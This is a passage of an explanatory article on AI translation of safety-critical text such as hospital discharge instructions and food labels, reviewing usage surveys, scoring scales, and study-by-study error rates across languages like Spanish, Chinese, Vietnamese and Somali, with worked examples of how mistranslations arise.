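# How AI assistants should handle safety-critical translation of labels and instructions

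## Who relies on AI translation of safety information, and how its errors are scored

Safety-critical translation covers text that a reader will act on and that could cause injury if mistranslated. Hospital discharge instructions, medicine labels and food ingredient lists are the common cases. In the past, either trained translators did this work or the text went untranslated. Today a phone app or an AI assistant can translate it in seconds, and whether anyone notices a mistake depends a good deal on which of the two languages the user can read.

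In an outgoing translation, the user can read the source but not the translation. For example, a doctor sending a child home from hospital types the instructions in English, an assistant translates them into Somali, and the parent leaves with the printout. The doctor knows what the printout should say but cannot tell whether it does. The parent can read the Somali and may notice a garbled word, but cannot compare it with the English.

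Suppose a traveller with a peanut allergy is in a shop abroad and can't read the label on a packet of biscuits. She photographs the ingredient list, and her phone shows it in English. This is an incoming translation, meaning that the user can read only the translation. If the translation omits peanuts, the list will still look ordinary, and she will have no reason to doubt it. A shop assistant could catch the error if the traveller thought to ask.

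Either the clinician who gives out instructions or the caregiver who receives them may use AI to translate them. Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues interviewed 20 caregivers and 22 clinicians in mid-2024 for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (2025). One paediatrician described printing out Google Translate's output and hoping an interpreter would be available to confirm it was accurate. A Spanish-speaking caregiver photographed a daughter's medicine instructions to find out how often to give the dose. A Mandarin speaker described the problem facing people who translate text they receive: "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not."

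### How many people use these tools

*Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people a month ask Google for help with a translation, and that they put about a trillion words through its products. Most of that is harmless, and the phrase people translate most often is "thank you".

The best figures on safety-critical use of AI translation concern clinicians. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 18% of US physicians had AI translation in their practice at the start of 2026, up from 14% in 2024. Among physicians who thought it relevant to their work, 57% already used it or expected to by the end of the year.

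European figures are much higher, but for a different population. Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings*, surveyed 443 health and psychosocial workers in Germany and Romania in late 2025. In the previous three months, 65% had used a translation app to get past a language barrier (74% in Germany, 52% in Romania). Only 20% had used a qualified interpreter. The researchers recruited through open invitations aimed at people who regularly face language barriers, so these numbers overstate use across the whole workforce. They also cover speech as well as text. Nearly everyone knew Google Translate and 83% had used it, while only 4% mentioned a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

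In Britain, one third of 2,500 frontline public service workers were using AI translation at work, according to research commissioned by the Chartered Institute of Linguists. They used it for medical consent forms and information about medication doses, among other things, often on their own phones or laptops. Slator's *AI and MT use in UK public services* notes that the fieldwork dates from February to April 2024, so current use is probably higher. Hospitals report less use. In *Translation in the NHS* (do Carmo and Herbert, 2025), about a quarter of 187 respondents at National Health Service trusts reported using machine translation, mostly without a policy, risk assessment or training, though trusts can hardly report what their staff do on personal devices.

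Patients are harder to count, and most of the evidence on them comes from interviews. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* (2026) describes 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers who got by with translation software and help from relatives, including their own children. About 27.3 million US residents prefer a language other than English, according to *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), and professional translation is often too slow to help them. Translating a hospital document can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more commonly takes days, and by then the patient has gone home.

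The only figure on how many travellers rely on AI translation comes from a company poll. The tutoring firm Preply found that 51% of American tourists relied solely on AI tools to communicate abroad, according to Unseen Japan's *Why AI Translation Makes For An Awkward Japan Trip*. The poll did not single out food labels, but some advice to people with allergies does. *Jet Lag & Juice Boxes*, from the US food allergy charity FARE, recommends Google Translate's photo function for labels in foreign shops, and Spokin's *Best Apps for Food Allergy and Celiac Travel* recommends ChatGPT as a second check on ingredient lists. Neither gives evidence that the tool is accurate enough for this use. In a 2024 Safer Tourism Foundation survey, 15% of travellers said that they or a companion had had an allergic reaction to food on holiday, according to *One in seven travellers affected by severe food allergies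 when travelling* (Fox, 2024).

### Neural translation systems and language models

Two kinds of software translate safety information. A neural machine translation system is a neural network built only to translate, and it is trained on sentences paired with their human translations. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained on a large amount of general text in many languages. This training enables it to translate and, among other things, simplify a passage, explain a term or ask the user a question.

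Neural systems and LLMs have different weaknesses. Neural systems have trouble with specialised terms and make limited use of context in long passages, as Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*. LLMs handle whole passages better, but they can lose track of material in the middle of a long text, and they sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible text with no basis in the source. Seattle Children's Hospital compared one of each before a trial of translated discharge instructions. Its language staff preferred the neural system's output on a small sample, and its informatics leaders also wanted the neural system because they feared hallucinations, according to Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. The distinction between the two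 has since become less clear. Google Translate began with statistical methods in 2006, moved to neural networks in 2016, and now draws on Google's Gemini models, so someone using a translation app may well be using an LLM.

Both kinds of system learn from examples and perform worse when they have few. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, such as Somali or Haitian Creole. Anyaegbuna and colleagues classify languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages with more than 1% of the archive are high-resource, and those with less than 0.1% are low-resource. In a language with very little text, the word for a feeding tube or a blood thinner may appear in the training data only a few times or never, so the system has to substitute a related term.

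Attempts to fix the problem are limited by the same shortage. The Seattle team tried to improve its neural system by training it on the hospital's own professionally translated leaflets. It had 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Simplified Chinese. The team could not do this for Somali because the vendor had not enabled that kind of training for the language.

The amount of text explains only part of the difference. Chinese has plenty, but the Seattle system still did badly in it, and Martos and colleagues connect this with how much Chinese sentence structure differs from English. Some evidence suggests that newer models have narrowed the gap. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested four LLMs released in 2025 and found no significant difference between high- and low-resource languages on automatic measures of similarity in meaning. These measures are a weak test of safety, though, because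 a sentence that has lost the word "not" can still score as very similar to the original.

### Scoring a translation

Human raters usually score translations on scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two of these scales, fluency and adequacy, date back to a 1993 evaluation by White and colleagues, according to *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is, whether or not it is correct. Adequacy is how much of the source's information the translation keeps. Medical studies commonly add scales for meaning, which is whether the translation preserves the substance and connotations of the original, and severity, which is the expected effect of any errors on the patient.

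An invented example shows how the scales come apart. The source is: "Give 5 mL twice a day. Do not give ibuprofen with this medicine." Two systems translate it. Put back into English so that the difference is visible, the clumsy version reads "To give 5 mL two time in day. Not to give ibuprofen with medicine this." The smooth version reads "Give 5 mL twice a day. Give ibuprofen with this medicine." A rater might score them like this:

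| Scale | What the rater judges | Clumsy version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Does it read naturally? | 2 | 5 |
| Adequacy | Is all the information there? | 5 | 3 |
| Meaning | Does the substance survive? | 5 | 2 |
| Severity | Could the errors affect care? | 5 | 1 |

A parent would trust the fluent translation, which could injure a child, over the clumsy one, which would embarrass a hospital but do no harm.

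Some of the most serious translation errors are hard for patients to notice. Martos and colleagues used a severity scale on which 1 means the error harms the patient, 2 that it impairs care, 3 that it delays care, 4 that its effect is unclear and 5 that it has none. Scores of 1 to 3 count as clinically impactful. One translation told parents to check that the "test tube" was in the right place before each feeding, where the original meant a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. Another kept "I do not feel good" but left out the instruction that followed, to take rescue medicines. Both errors scored 1, and both translations read as normal sentences. Two errors that scored as less serious are easier to notice. A patient who reads that surgery may cause "changes in poetry" (the original had "sensation"), or who finds an unintelligible word in a list of reasons to call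 the cardiologist, at least knows that something has gone wrong. The scale records what an error could do to the patient but doesn't separately score whether the patient could spot it, which matters nearly as much for an incoming translation. Even bad grammar is an unreliable warning. In a museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors who knew no Spanish failed to pick out faulty translations from Spanish into English, including the ungrammatical ones.

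The scores depend on the raters' judgement. In Seattle, professional translators scored the sections without knowing whether a machine or a colleague had produced them, and referred errors to two paediatricians when the clinical effect was uncertain. Raters can still disagree over a single word. In the LLM translation test described in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), one reviewer lowered a translation's score to 3 for rendering "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*. On review, the team decided the term was acceptable.

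### Errors per sentence, per section and per document

A published error rate means little unless the reader knows what it counts. Studies report the share of sentences, sections (in Seattle, passages of roughly 30 to 80 words) or whole documents that contain at least one error. The document figure is almost always the highest, because a longer text has more places for an error to occur. If a system gets 98% of sentences right and its errors fall at random, about a third of 20-sentence documents will contain an error.

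The Seattle trial shows how much an error rate can depend on whether errors are counted per section or per document. It tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 sets of instructions issued in 2023 and 2024, which the researchers divided into 148 sections. In Vietnamese, 41% of sections had a clinically impactful error, but 82% of complete instruction sets did. In Spanish, the machine and the professional translators each had such errors in ten sections, but the machine's were spread over eight patients' instructions and the professionals' over four. With numbers this small, that difference could be chance. Still, the count per document is the one that describes a parent's risk, because a parent takes home the whole document.

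Studies also differ in which errors they count. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 comparison by Kong and colleagues in which GPT-4 translated about 89% of Russian sentences accurately and Google Translate about 80%. In the same test, at most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. The results sound alarming if only the accuracy rates are quoted, and reassuring if only the rate of potentially harmful errors is.

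### The four responses open to an assistant

A conventional translation app returns a translation for whatever text it receives. An assistant built on an LLM has more choice.

The assistant can translate plainly, with no added caution. It can hedge, by giving the translation with a specific statement of what is uncertain and how to check it. For example, it might tell the traveller, "The fourth ingredient could mean peanuts or nuts in general. Show this word to someone in the shop." A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is not a hedge, because it gives her nothing to check. The assistant can ask for an image of the original, or a clearer one, before it translates. That makes sense if she has typed in half the list by hand, or if her photo cuts off the line where an allergen warning would be. Finally, it can abstain, by withholding all or part of the translation and saying where to get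 a reliable one. For the doctor with the Somali instructions, that would mean sending the dosing lines to the hospital's translators.

Declining to translate can also be unsafe. A traveller who gets no translation can put the biscuits back, but a parent who already has the medicine at home and a child who needs it tonight may have to guess the dose from a page in English.

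## Measured error rates in translated patient instructions, by language

Most of the human-scored evidence on safety-critical translation comes from hospital discharge instructions translated from English. In a 2011 test of patient leaflets, when Google Translate still used statistical methods, only 60% of its Spanish translations were accurate and 4% contained a serious error. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) cites that result and tests the neural system that replaced the statistical one.

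### Google Translate in 2019 and 2020

Khoong's team took 100 sets of instructions that emergency clinicians had typed for patients, oversampling those that involved medication changes. They used Google Translate to translate all 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, and bilingual translators put the output back into English. Two clinicians marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and a third settled disagreements. A second translator rechecked the sentences marked inaccurate, in case the error came from the translation back into English.

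Google Translate translated 92% of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The clinicians judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. Of the 82 sentences about medicines, 6% were potentially harmful in Spanish and 16% in Chinese, compared with 2% and 5% of the sentences that explained a diagnosis or test result.

Google Translate mistranslated 41% of sentences with a spelling or grammar error when translating into Chinese, and 20% when translating into Spanish. After adjusting for other features of the text, Khoong and colleagues found that such an error multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by about 2.6 in both languages. A test that uses only carefully edited leaflets will miss this problem.

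For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues recruited 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care, because clinicians comparing one English text with another may not notice what confuses a patient. The volunteers, recruited between March 2019 and February 2020, spoke seven languages between them. Each read Google's translations of 20 common instructions and explained in English what each one meant, and a researcher recorded whether the intended meaning was preserved. It was preserved in 94% of readings in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian.

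The figures at the bottom of that list depend on very few people. Only two volunteers read the Armenian, so 55% means 22 of 40 readings, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 71%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats two people's verdicts on the same sentence as independent. The volunteers also read English well and had lived in the United States for 23 years on average, which must have helped them guess what clumsy instructions meant, so a patient who arrived last month would probably understand less.

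Lay readers and clinicians found similar error rates in Spanish and Chinese. The lay readers in Taira and colleagues' study judged 6% of the Spanish translations and 18% of the Chinese ones to be wrong, while the clinicians in Khoong's earlier study judged 8% and 19% to be wrong.

### ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate compared

Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, compared both tools with professional translations of 20 standardised instructions. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both tools scored about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, however, ChatGPT-4 made potentially clinically significant errors in 33.3% of cases and Google Translate in 23.3%, compared with 8.3% for the professionals.

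Gonzalez said in Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) that the team expected AI translations to fall short of professional ones in any non-European language with a small digital footprint. The group's test of GPT-4o only partly supported that prediction. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters scored the model's Armenian translations far below professional ones but its Bengali translations level with them.

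Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025). Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. Their accuracy was lowest in Russian, at about 89% and 80%, even though Russian has plenty of text online. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the Russian result to clinicians' long, multi-clause sentences. But the tools translated clinicians' English into all three languages, so long sentences can't be the whole explanation.

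Google Translate's accuracy in Chinese seems to have improved. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024), a conference poster from the same research group, gives early figures of 89.5% for Google and 94.6% for GPT on 50 real sets of instructions. Google's figure five years earlier was 81%, but on a different sample of instructions, so some of the rise could come from easier text.

### The Seattle trial

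Martos and colleagues ran the most informative of these comparisons, because they tested instructions that a hospital had actually issued and scored professional translations of the same text in the same way. The 34 sets of instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243, and 27 came from templates. A commercial translation vendor and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. In a small pilot, extra training on the hospital's own leaflets had improved only the Vietnamese output, so the team used the customised system for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other three languages.

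Two professional translators per language scored the translations, and neither had worked on them. They scored six sets of instructions as practice, discussed their differences, and then divided the 148 sections between them. The same person scored both the machine and professional versions of each instruction, at separate times and with neither labelled, so a strict scorer would be strict with both. Scorers may still have recognised the machine translations from their awkward phrasing.

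The machine and the professionals each made clinically impactful errors in 7% of Spanish sections. The machine's rate of these errors was higher than the professionals' in Vietnamese (41% versus 14%), Chinese (52% versus 20%) and Somali (92% versus 13%).

Nearly all the machine-translated Somali sections contained a serious error. Across all sections, the machine translations had an average severity score of 2.43 out of 5 (higher is better), between "impairs care" and "delays care". Professional translations averaged 4.47.

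For Spanish, the team had decided in advance that machine translation would count as no worse than professional translation if the confidence interval for the difference stayed below 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Machine translation met this standard for adequacy and severity but just missed it for meaning, where the interval reached exactly 0.20. It was also clearly less fluent (3.82 against 4.20), but the trial found no sign that it was more dangerous.

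### From sections to whole documents

The section rates can be used to estimate how many complete sets of instructions contain an error. Suppose each section has the same chance *p* of a clinically impactful error, and errors in different sections are independent. A document with *n* sections then has no such errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Seattle instructions averaged 148 ÷ 34 = 4.35 sections each. That gives 1 − 0.932^4.35, or about 26% of documents, for the machine's Spanish and 1 − 0.48^4.35, or about 96%, for its Chinese. The table shows the same calculation for every language beside what Martos and colleagues observed.

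| Language and translator | Sections with an impactful error | Documents expected to have one | Documents that had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 26% | 23.5% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | almost 100% | 97% |
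| Somali, professional | 13% | 45% | 32% |

The observed figure is lower than the expected one in every row, for two reasons.

Errors cluster by document. A document about an unusual operation may repeat the same difficult term in several sections, so it has many errors while others have none. The clearest case is the professionals' Spanish translations, where all ten faulty sections were in four documents.

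The other reason is that documents vary in length. If 52% of sections in a language have an error, two documents of four sections each have about a 5% chance apiece of being error-free. If the same eight sections were divided into a document of one and a document of seven, the short one would have a 48% chance and the long one less than 1%, raising the average to about 24%. In Seattle, the shortest instructions would have made one or two sections, and the longest at least fifteen.

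By the same formula, only about 1.2% of sections could have an impactful error if 95% of average-length documents are to be free of them. The lowest rate in the trial was 7%, for both machine and professional translation. Clustering of errors within documents would raise the allowable rate a little, but not to 7%.

The error rates from Khoong and colleagues also look worse when calculated per patient instead of per sentence. Each set of instructions averaged about six and a half sentences. If potentially harmful errors occurred independently, a rate of 2% of Spanish sentences would mean that about 14% of patients took home a potentially harmful instruction, and 8% of Chinese sentences would mean about 41%. The true figures were probably lower, again because errors cluster.

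### Errors by professional translators

The professional translations were far from error-free. A commercial vendor translated 34 sets of instructions into Chinese, and another professional translator found clinically impactful errors in 59% of them. In Vietnamese, the figure was 38%. Hospitals treat professional translation as the safe option, and it was much safer than machine translation in three of the four languages.

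Some of this may be due to strict scoring, since translators often disagree about each other's choices and the scale counts a possible delay as impactful. The trial can't separate the effect of strict scorers from that of careless vendors. But the Chinese scorers, for example, applied the same standard to both versions, so the machine's extra errors are more trustworthy than its total. Those extra errors came to about 32 percentage points in Chinese, 27 in Vietnamese, 79 in Somali and none in Spanish.

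If a study doesn't include professional translations for comparison, a 10% error rate could mean either a weak system or a demanding reviewer.

### Human-scored tests of later models

Reviewers have also scored some newer language models, mostly on small samples. The best result is in Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* describes a test of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 sets of free-text instructions from the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters reviewed the translations, and any that scored 3 or lower received a second review. Average scores ranged from 4.8 for fluency to 5.0 for completeness and severity. Reviewers flagged only one translation, because of its word for concussion, and later accepted it.

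That leaves no unacceptable translations in 100, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The team had no professional translations to compare against. The instructions came from real clinicians and included their typos, but the researchers had refined the prompt on batches of similar text, so someone who pastes the same instructions into a chat window with the word "translate" may not get the same quality. Even so, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* supports the Seattle finding that Spanish is the easy case.

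The evidence for other languages is thinner. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024. Emergency physicians wrote four sets of instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, and one hospital translator per language scored the translations. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference between tools was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

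Copilot and Google each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian sets and one of the four Portuguese sets. ChatGPT-4 produced none, and no tool produced any in Vietnamese. However, *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* reports that reviewers found a high rate of errors when an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, translated two urology leaflets into Vietnamese.

Two tests from the second half of 2026 used other kinds of medical text. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) covers Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with very little text online. Raters compared human and LLM translations of 100 medical documents on five-point scales. The humans averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, while the LLM averaged 4.18 and 3.86. The LLM was reliably worse, but 4.18 is a respectable score for a language this small, and far above the 2.59 that Azure's Somali translations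 scored for adequacy. However, the Tetun team wanted translations good enough for a training dataset and didn't count errors that could hurt a patient.

Translation quality within a language can also depend on the model. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, blinded experts rated Gemini highest, DeepSeek close behind and ChatGPT lowest on every quality they scored. The study used only five reports, and the ranking may change with newer models.

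### Translation into English, and between other languages

Almost all these tests translate from English, which suits a doctor writing for a patient. A traveller reading a foreign food label needs translation into English, and there is much less evidence about that. A 2024 systematic review, cited by Kokorelias and colleagues, found that AI tools make more errors when translating into English than out of it. This is a little surprising, since the systems were trained on more English than any other language. One possible reason is that the errors come from misinterpreting the source text, which is more likely when it is in Somali or Korean than in English.

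*Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* tested translation in this direction, using open models to translate Korean psychiatric notes into English. The researchers checked every note by hand for misinterpretations, omissions and additions, and assessed whether each error could change the diagnosis. A similar count for ingredient lists, assessing whether each error could hide an allergen, would be more useful to travellers than any of the discharge-instruction studies.

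Language pairs that don't include English can be harder for conventional translation systems. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used transcribed conversations from heart and lung clinics in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters rated Japanese translations of 40 exchanges on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's median score was 5 and Google Translate's was 2.

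This gap is much larger than any between the two kinds of system in discharge instructions. It is partly due to the study's design, which excluded every exchange that all the tools had translated identically. It is probably also partly due to the material, because spoken Chinese leaves out much that the listener can infer. The researchers told GPT-4o who was speaking and in what kind of clinic, while Google had only the transcript. Labels contain no dialogue, so the result is weak evidence of how either system would translate them.

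### Four models from 2025, scored without human raters

Anyaegbuna and colleagues were able to test newer models on more languages because they didn't use bilingual reviewers, who are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find. They gave 22 English leaflets to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Half were official vaccine information statements and half were American Cancer Society guides. Each model translated every leaflet into eight languages and then, in a separate session without access to the original, translated its own output back into English.

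The program LaBSE compared each back-translation with the original English. It represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and scores how close the two lists are, with 1 as a perfect match. Spanish averaged 0.954, Vietnamese 0.953, Haitian Creole 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950. The difference between high-resource and low-resource languages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). The team also checked whether a model might be correcting its own mistakes when it translated the text back into English. Using a different model for the back-translation changed the average score by less than 0.001.

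These scores are decent evidence against wholesale failure. If the newer models mistranslated Haitian Creole as badly as Azure mistranslated Somali in Seattle, the back-translated English would probably differ greatly from the original. Two years earlier, ChatGPT-4 had made potentially significant errors in a third of its Haitian Creole translations, so it is reasonable to think translation quality has improved.

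The scores change too little when a translation loses a "not" to show how often translations contain dangerous errors. They may also favor literal translations. When translated back into English in the same way, the study's professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94, and three of the four models matched or beat 0.94. This is more likely because a translation that sticks closely to the English wording comes back closer to the original, whether or not it reads well to a patient, than because the models translate better than professionals.

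Two other measures did show a gap. COMET, a program that scores a translation partly by comparing it with a professional one, gave high-resource languages an average of 0.879 and low-resource languages 0.837, a statistically significant difference. The four models' translations also differed from each other most in Haitian Creole. These results make it hard to conclude that there is no gap, but they don't prove that the low-resource translations contain more mistakes, because a sentence can often be translated well in several ways, and a language with little published medical text has fewer settled conventions.

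The choice of languages also matters. Tagalog is low-resource by the study's definition, but Taira's volunteers ranked it second of seven languages in 2019, even with a much older system. Medical Tagalog borrows heavily from English, and the models left 68% of the translatable medical terms in English. Haitian Creole is the more informative example, and the study did not include Somali or Armenian.

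The test documents were leaflets that public health agencies and charities edit carefully and publish in many languages, so the models may have seen both the originals and the professional translations in training. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tried to test for this by shuffling the sentences. Most scores hardly changed, though Claude Opus 4.5's score in Tagalog fell by 6%. The leaflets also differ from the notes a tired clinician might write, which can contain misspelled drug names. The researchers say their data can't justify relaxing human review of critical documents.

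### Why the published rates don't form a league table

The table below lists the human-scored results by language. "Impactful" means clinically impactful on the Seattle scale. Averages are out of 5, and higher is better.

| Language | System and date | What raters scored | Raters | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Google Translate, published 2019 | 647 sentences | Clinicians, from back-translation | 92% accurate; 2% potentially harmful | Khoong and colleagues |
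| Spanish | Google Translate, 2019–20 | 20 phrases | 5 lay volunteers | 94% kept their meaning | Taira and colleagues |
| Spanish | Azure AI Translator, instructions from 2023–24 | 148 sections | 2 translators | 7% impactful; professionals 7% | Martos and colleagues |
| Spanish | Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructions from 2024 | 100 instruction sets | 2 physicians, 2 interpreters | None unacceptable after review | *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* |
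| Chinese | Google Translate, published 2019 | 647 sentences | Clinicians, from back-translation | 81% accurate; 8% potentially harmful | Khoong and colleagues |
| Chinese | Google Translate, 2019–20 | 20 phrases | 3 lay volunteers | 82% kept their meaning | Taira and colleagues |
| Chinese | Azure AI Translator, instructions from 2023–24 | 148 sections | 2 translators | 52% impactful; professionals 20% | Martos and colleagues |
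| Vietnamese | Google Translate, 2019–20 | 20 phrases | 2 lay volunteers | 77.5% kept their meaning | Taira and colleagues |
| Vietnamese | Azure AI Translator, instructions from 2023–24 | 148 sections | 2 translators | 41% impactful; professionals 14% | Martos and colleagues |
| Vietnamese | ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate, September 2024 | 4 instruction sets | 1 translator | None potentially harmful | Wu and colleagues |
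| Somali | Azure AI Translator, instructions from 2023–24 | 148 sections | 2 translators | 92% impactful; professionals 13% | Martos and colleagues |
| Haitian Creole | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, published 2024 | 20 standardised instruction sets | Bilingual raters | Potentially significant errors: 33.3% and 23.3%; professionals 8.3% | Brewster and colleagues |
| Russian | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, published 2025 | Sentences | Research team | About 89% and 80% accurate | Kong and colleagues |
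| Armenian | Google Translate, 2019–20 | 20 phrases | 2 lay volunteers | 55% kept their meaning | Taira and colleagues |
| Armenian and Bengali | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 20 texts | Linguists, clinicians and caregivers | Average quality 2.4 and 3.6; professionals 3.6 and 3.5 | Brewster and colleagues |
| Farsi | Google Translate, 2019–20 | 20 phrases | 2 lay volunteers | 67.5% kept their meaning | Taira and colleagues |
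| Albanian | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, September 2024 | 4 instruction sets | 1 translator | Average 3.75 and 3.19 | Wu and colleagues |
| Tetun | An LLM, published 2026 | 100 medical documents | Human raters | Average accuracy 4.18; human translators 4.53 | *Labadain-MedQA* |

The three Vietnamese rows show why it's a mistake to rank these numbers. The rate goes from about a fifth in 2019 to about twice that, then to zero in September 2024, because the studies differed, not because translation got worse and then improved. Taira's volunteers judged single stock phrases, while the Seattle translators judged whole passages, which have more room for a mistake. Wu and colleagues had one translator and four short texts, and zero harmful results out of four is compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

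Measured error rates also depend on the source text and on how a study defines an error. A standardised leaflet has been edited, while a free-text note may contain abbreviations that even another doctor would have to think about. Khoong's clinicians judged whether a sentence's content was right and read only English, so they could not have noticed text that was accurate but hard for a Chinese reader to follow, whereas the Seattle scorers read the Chinese.

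Even within the Seattle trial, the scores don't reliably show how much better the Chinese translations were than the Somali ones, because different people scored each language, as Martos and colleagues point out. Comparing machine and professional translations within one language is safer, since the same people scored both.

Some patterns recur across studies with very different methods. Spanish translations are usually the most accurate. Armenian came last with Google Translate in 2019 and did badly again with GPT-4o five years later. One exception to the pattern for Spanish is an earlier test of Google Translate on counselling information for common medicines, which, according to Chao and colleagues, found 77% accuracy in Chinese and only 38% in Spanish.

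This table is not a good way to estimate the error rate for a language that nobody has tested on the system in question. Predictions based on how much text a language has online would have been wrong for both Chinese, which has a great deal but had errors in half the sections Azure translated, and Bengali, which has much less but in which GPT-4o matched the professionals.

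## How translated instructions and medicine labels come to say the wrong thing

An emergency doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could speak to a kidney specialist. In a hospital, "hold" means to stop giving a medicine. Google Translate mistranslated it as "keep" in Spanish and "keep taking" in Chinese. Khoong and colleagues included the sentence in their 2019 test and rated both errors life-threatening.

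"Hold" forbids taking the medicine, but the sentence has no "not" to mark it as a prohibition. The doctor could have written: "Stop taking your kidney medicine. Do not start again until you have spoken to your kidney doctor." Naming the medicine would have been even safer, since someone with kidney disease may take several.

### Typos, abbreviations and long sentences

In the same study, a clinician left the "r" out of "strain" and wrote that another patient had a "low back stain". Google Translate translated the typo literally, using a word for "patch" in Spanish and "spot" in Chinese. A spelling checker accepts "stain", and writers can miss the error because they tend to see the word they meant to type. This typo was harmless, but one in a dose might not be, so an assistant that suspects a typo should ask the writer about it before translating.

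Translation software mistranslates abbreviations when it ignores the context. One Chinese translation turned "the ED", meaning the emergency department, into the education department. But Google Translate's error rate for sentences with abbreviations was only slightly higher than for all sentences, at 11% compared with 8% in Spanish and 22% compared with 19% in Chinese.

Translators who reviewed three AI tools for Wu and colleagues complained about "PCP", the American abbreviation for a primary care physician. Google Translate left it in English. ChatGPT-4 and Copilot translated it, but Albanian readers still couldn't have told which doctor to call. The doctor's name and phone number would be better than any translation. Google Translate also replaced the abbreviation for one diagnosis with its Portuguese equivalent, but Brazilian patients don't know medical conditions by their abbreviations.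 Writing the diagnosis out in full would fix that.

Long sentences give translation software more chances to attach a condition to the wrong action. One patient was told to see a primary care doctor the next day for refills, and to seek immediate care for confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. The Spanish translation was accurate, but in the Chinese one, a patient with those symptoms was supposed to go to the family doctor tomorrow for a refill and also seek treatment immediately. Putting the emergency instruction first, in its own sentence, would have kept the two instructions separate.

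Another long sentence listed reasons to return to the emergency department, including "if you pass out". This became "if it happens outside" in Spanish and "if you pass" in Chinese. Khoong blamed the complicated sentence structure, according to Kurtzman, who wrote about the study for the University of California. But "pass out" is also an idiom whose meaning can't be worked out from its words, so it might have failed in a short sentence too, and "faint" would have been safer. Kurtzman gives another example, "skip a meal", which Google translated into Chinese as jumping over a meal.

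Only ten sentences in the study contained colloquial English like this, but four of their Chinese translations were potentially harmful. None of their Spanish translations were. After adjustment for other features of the text, colloquial wording multiplied the odds of a harmful Chinese translation by 5.9. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to almost 25, because there were so few sentences.

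### Wrong terms and untranslated terms

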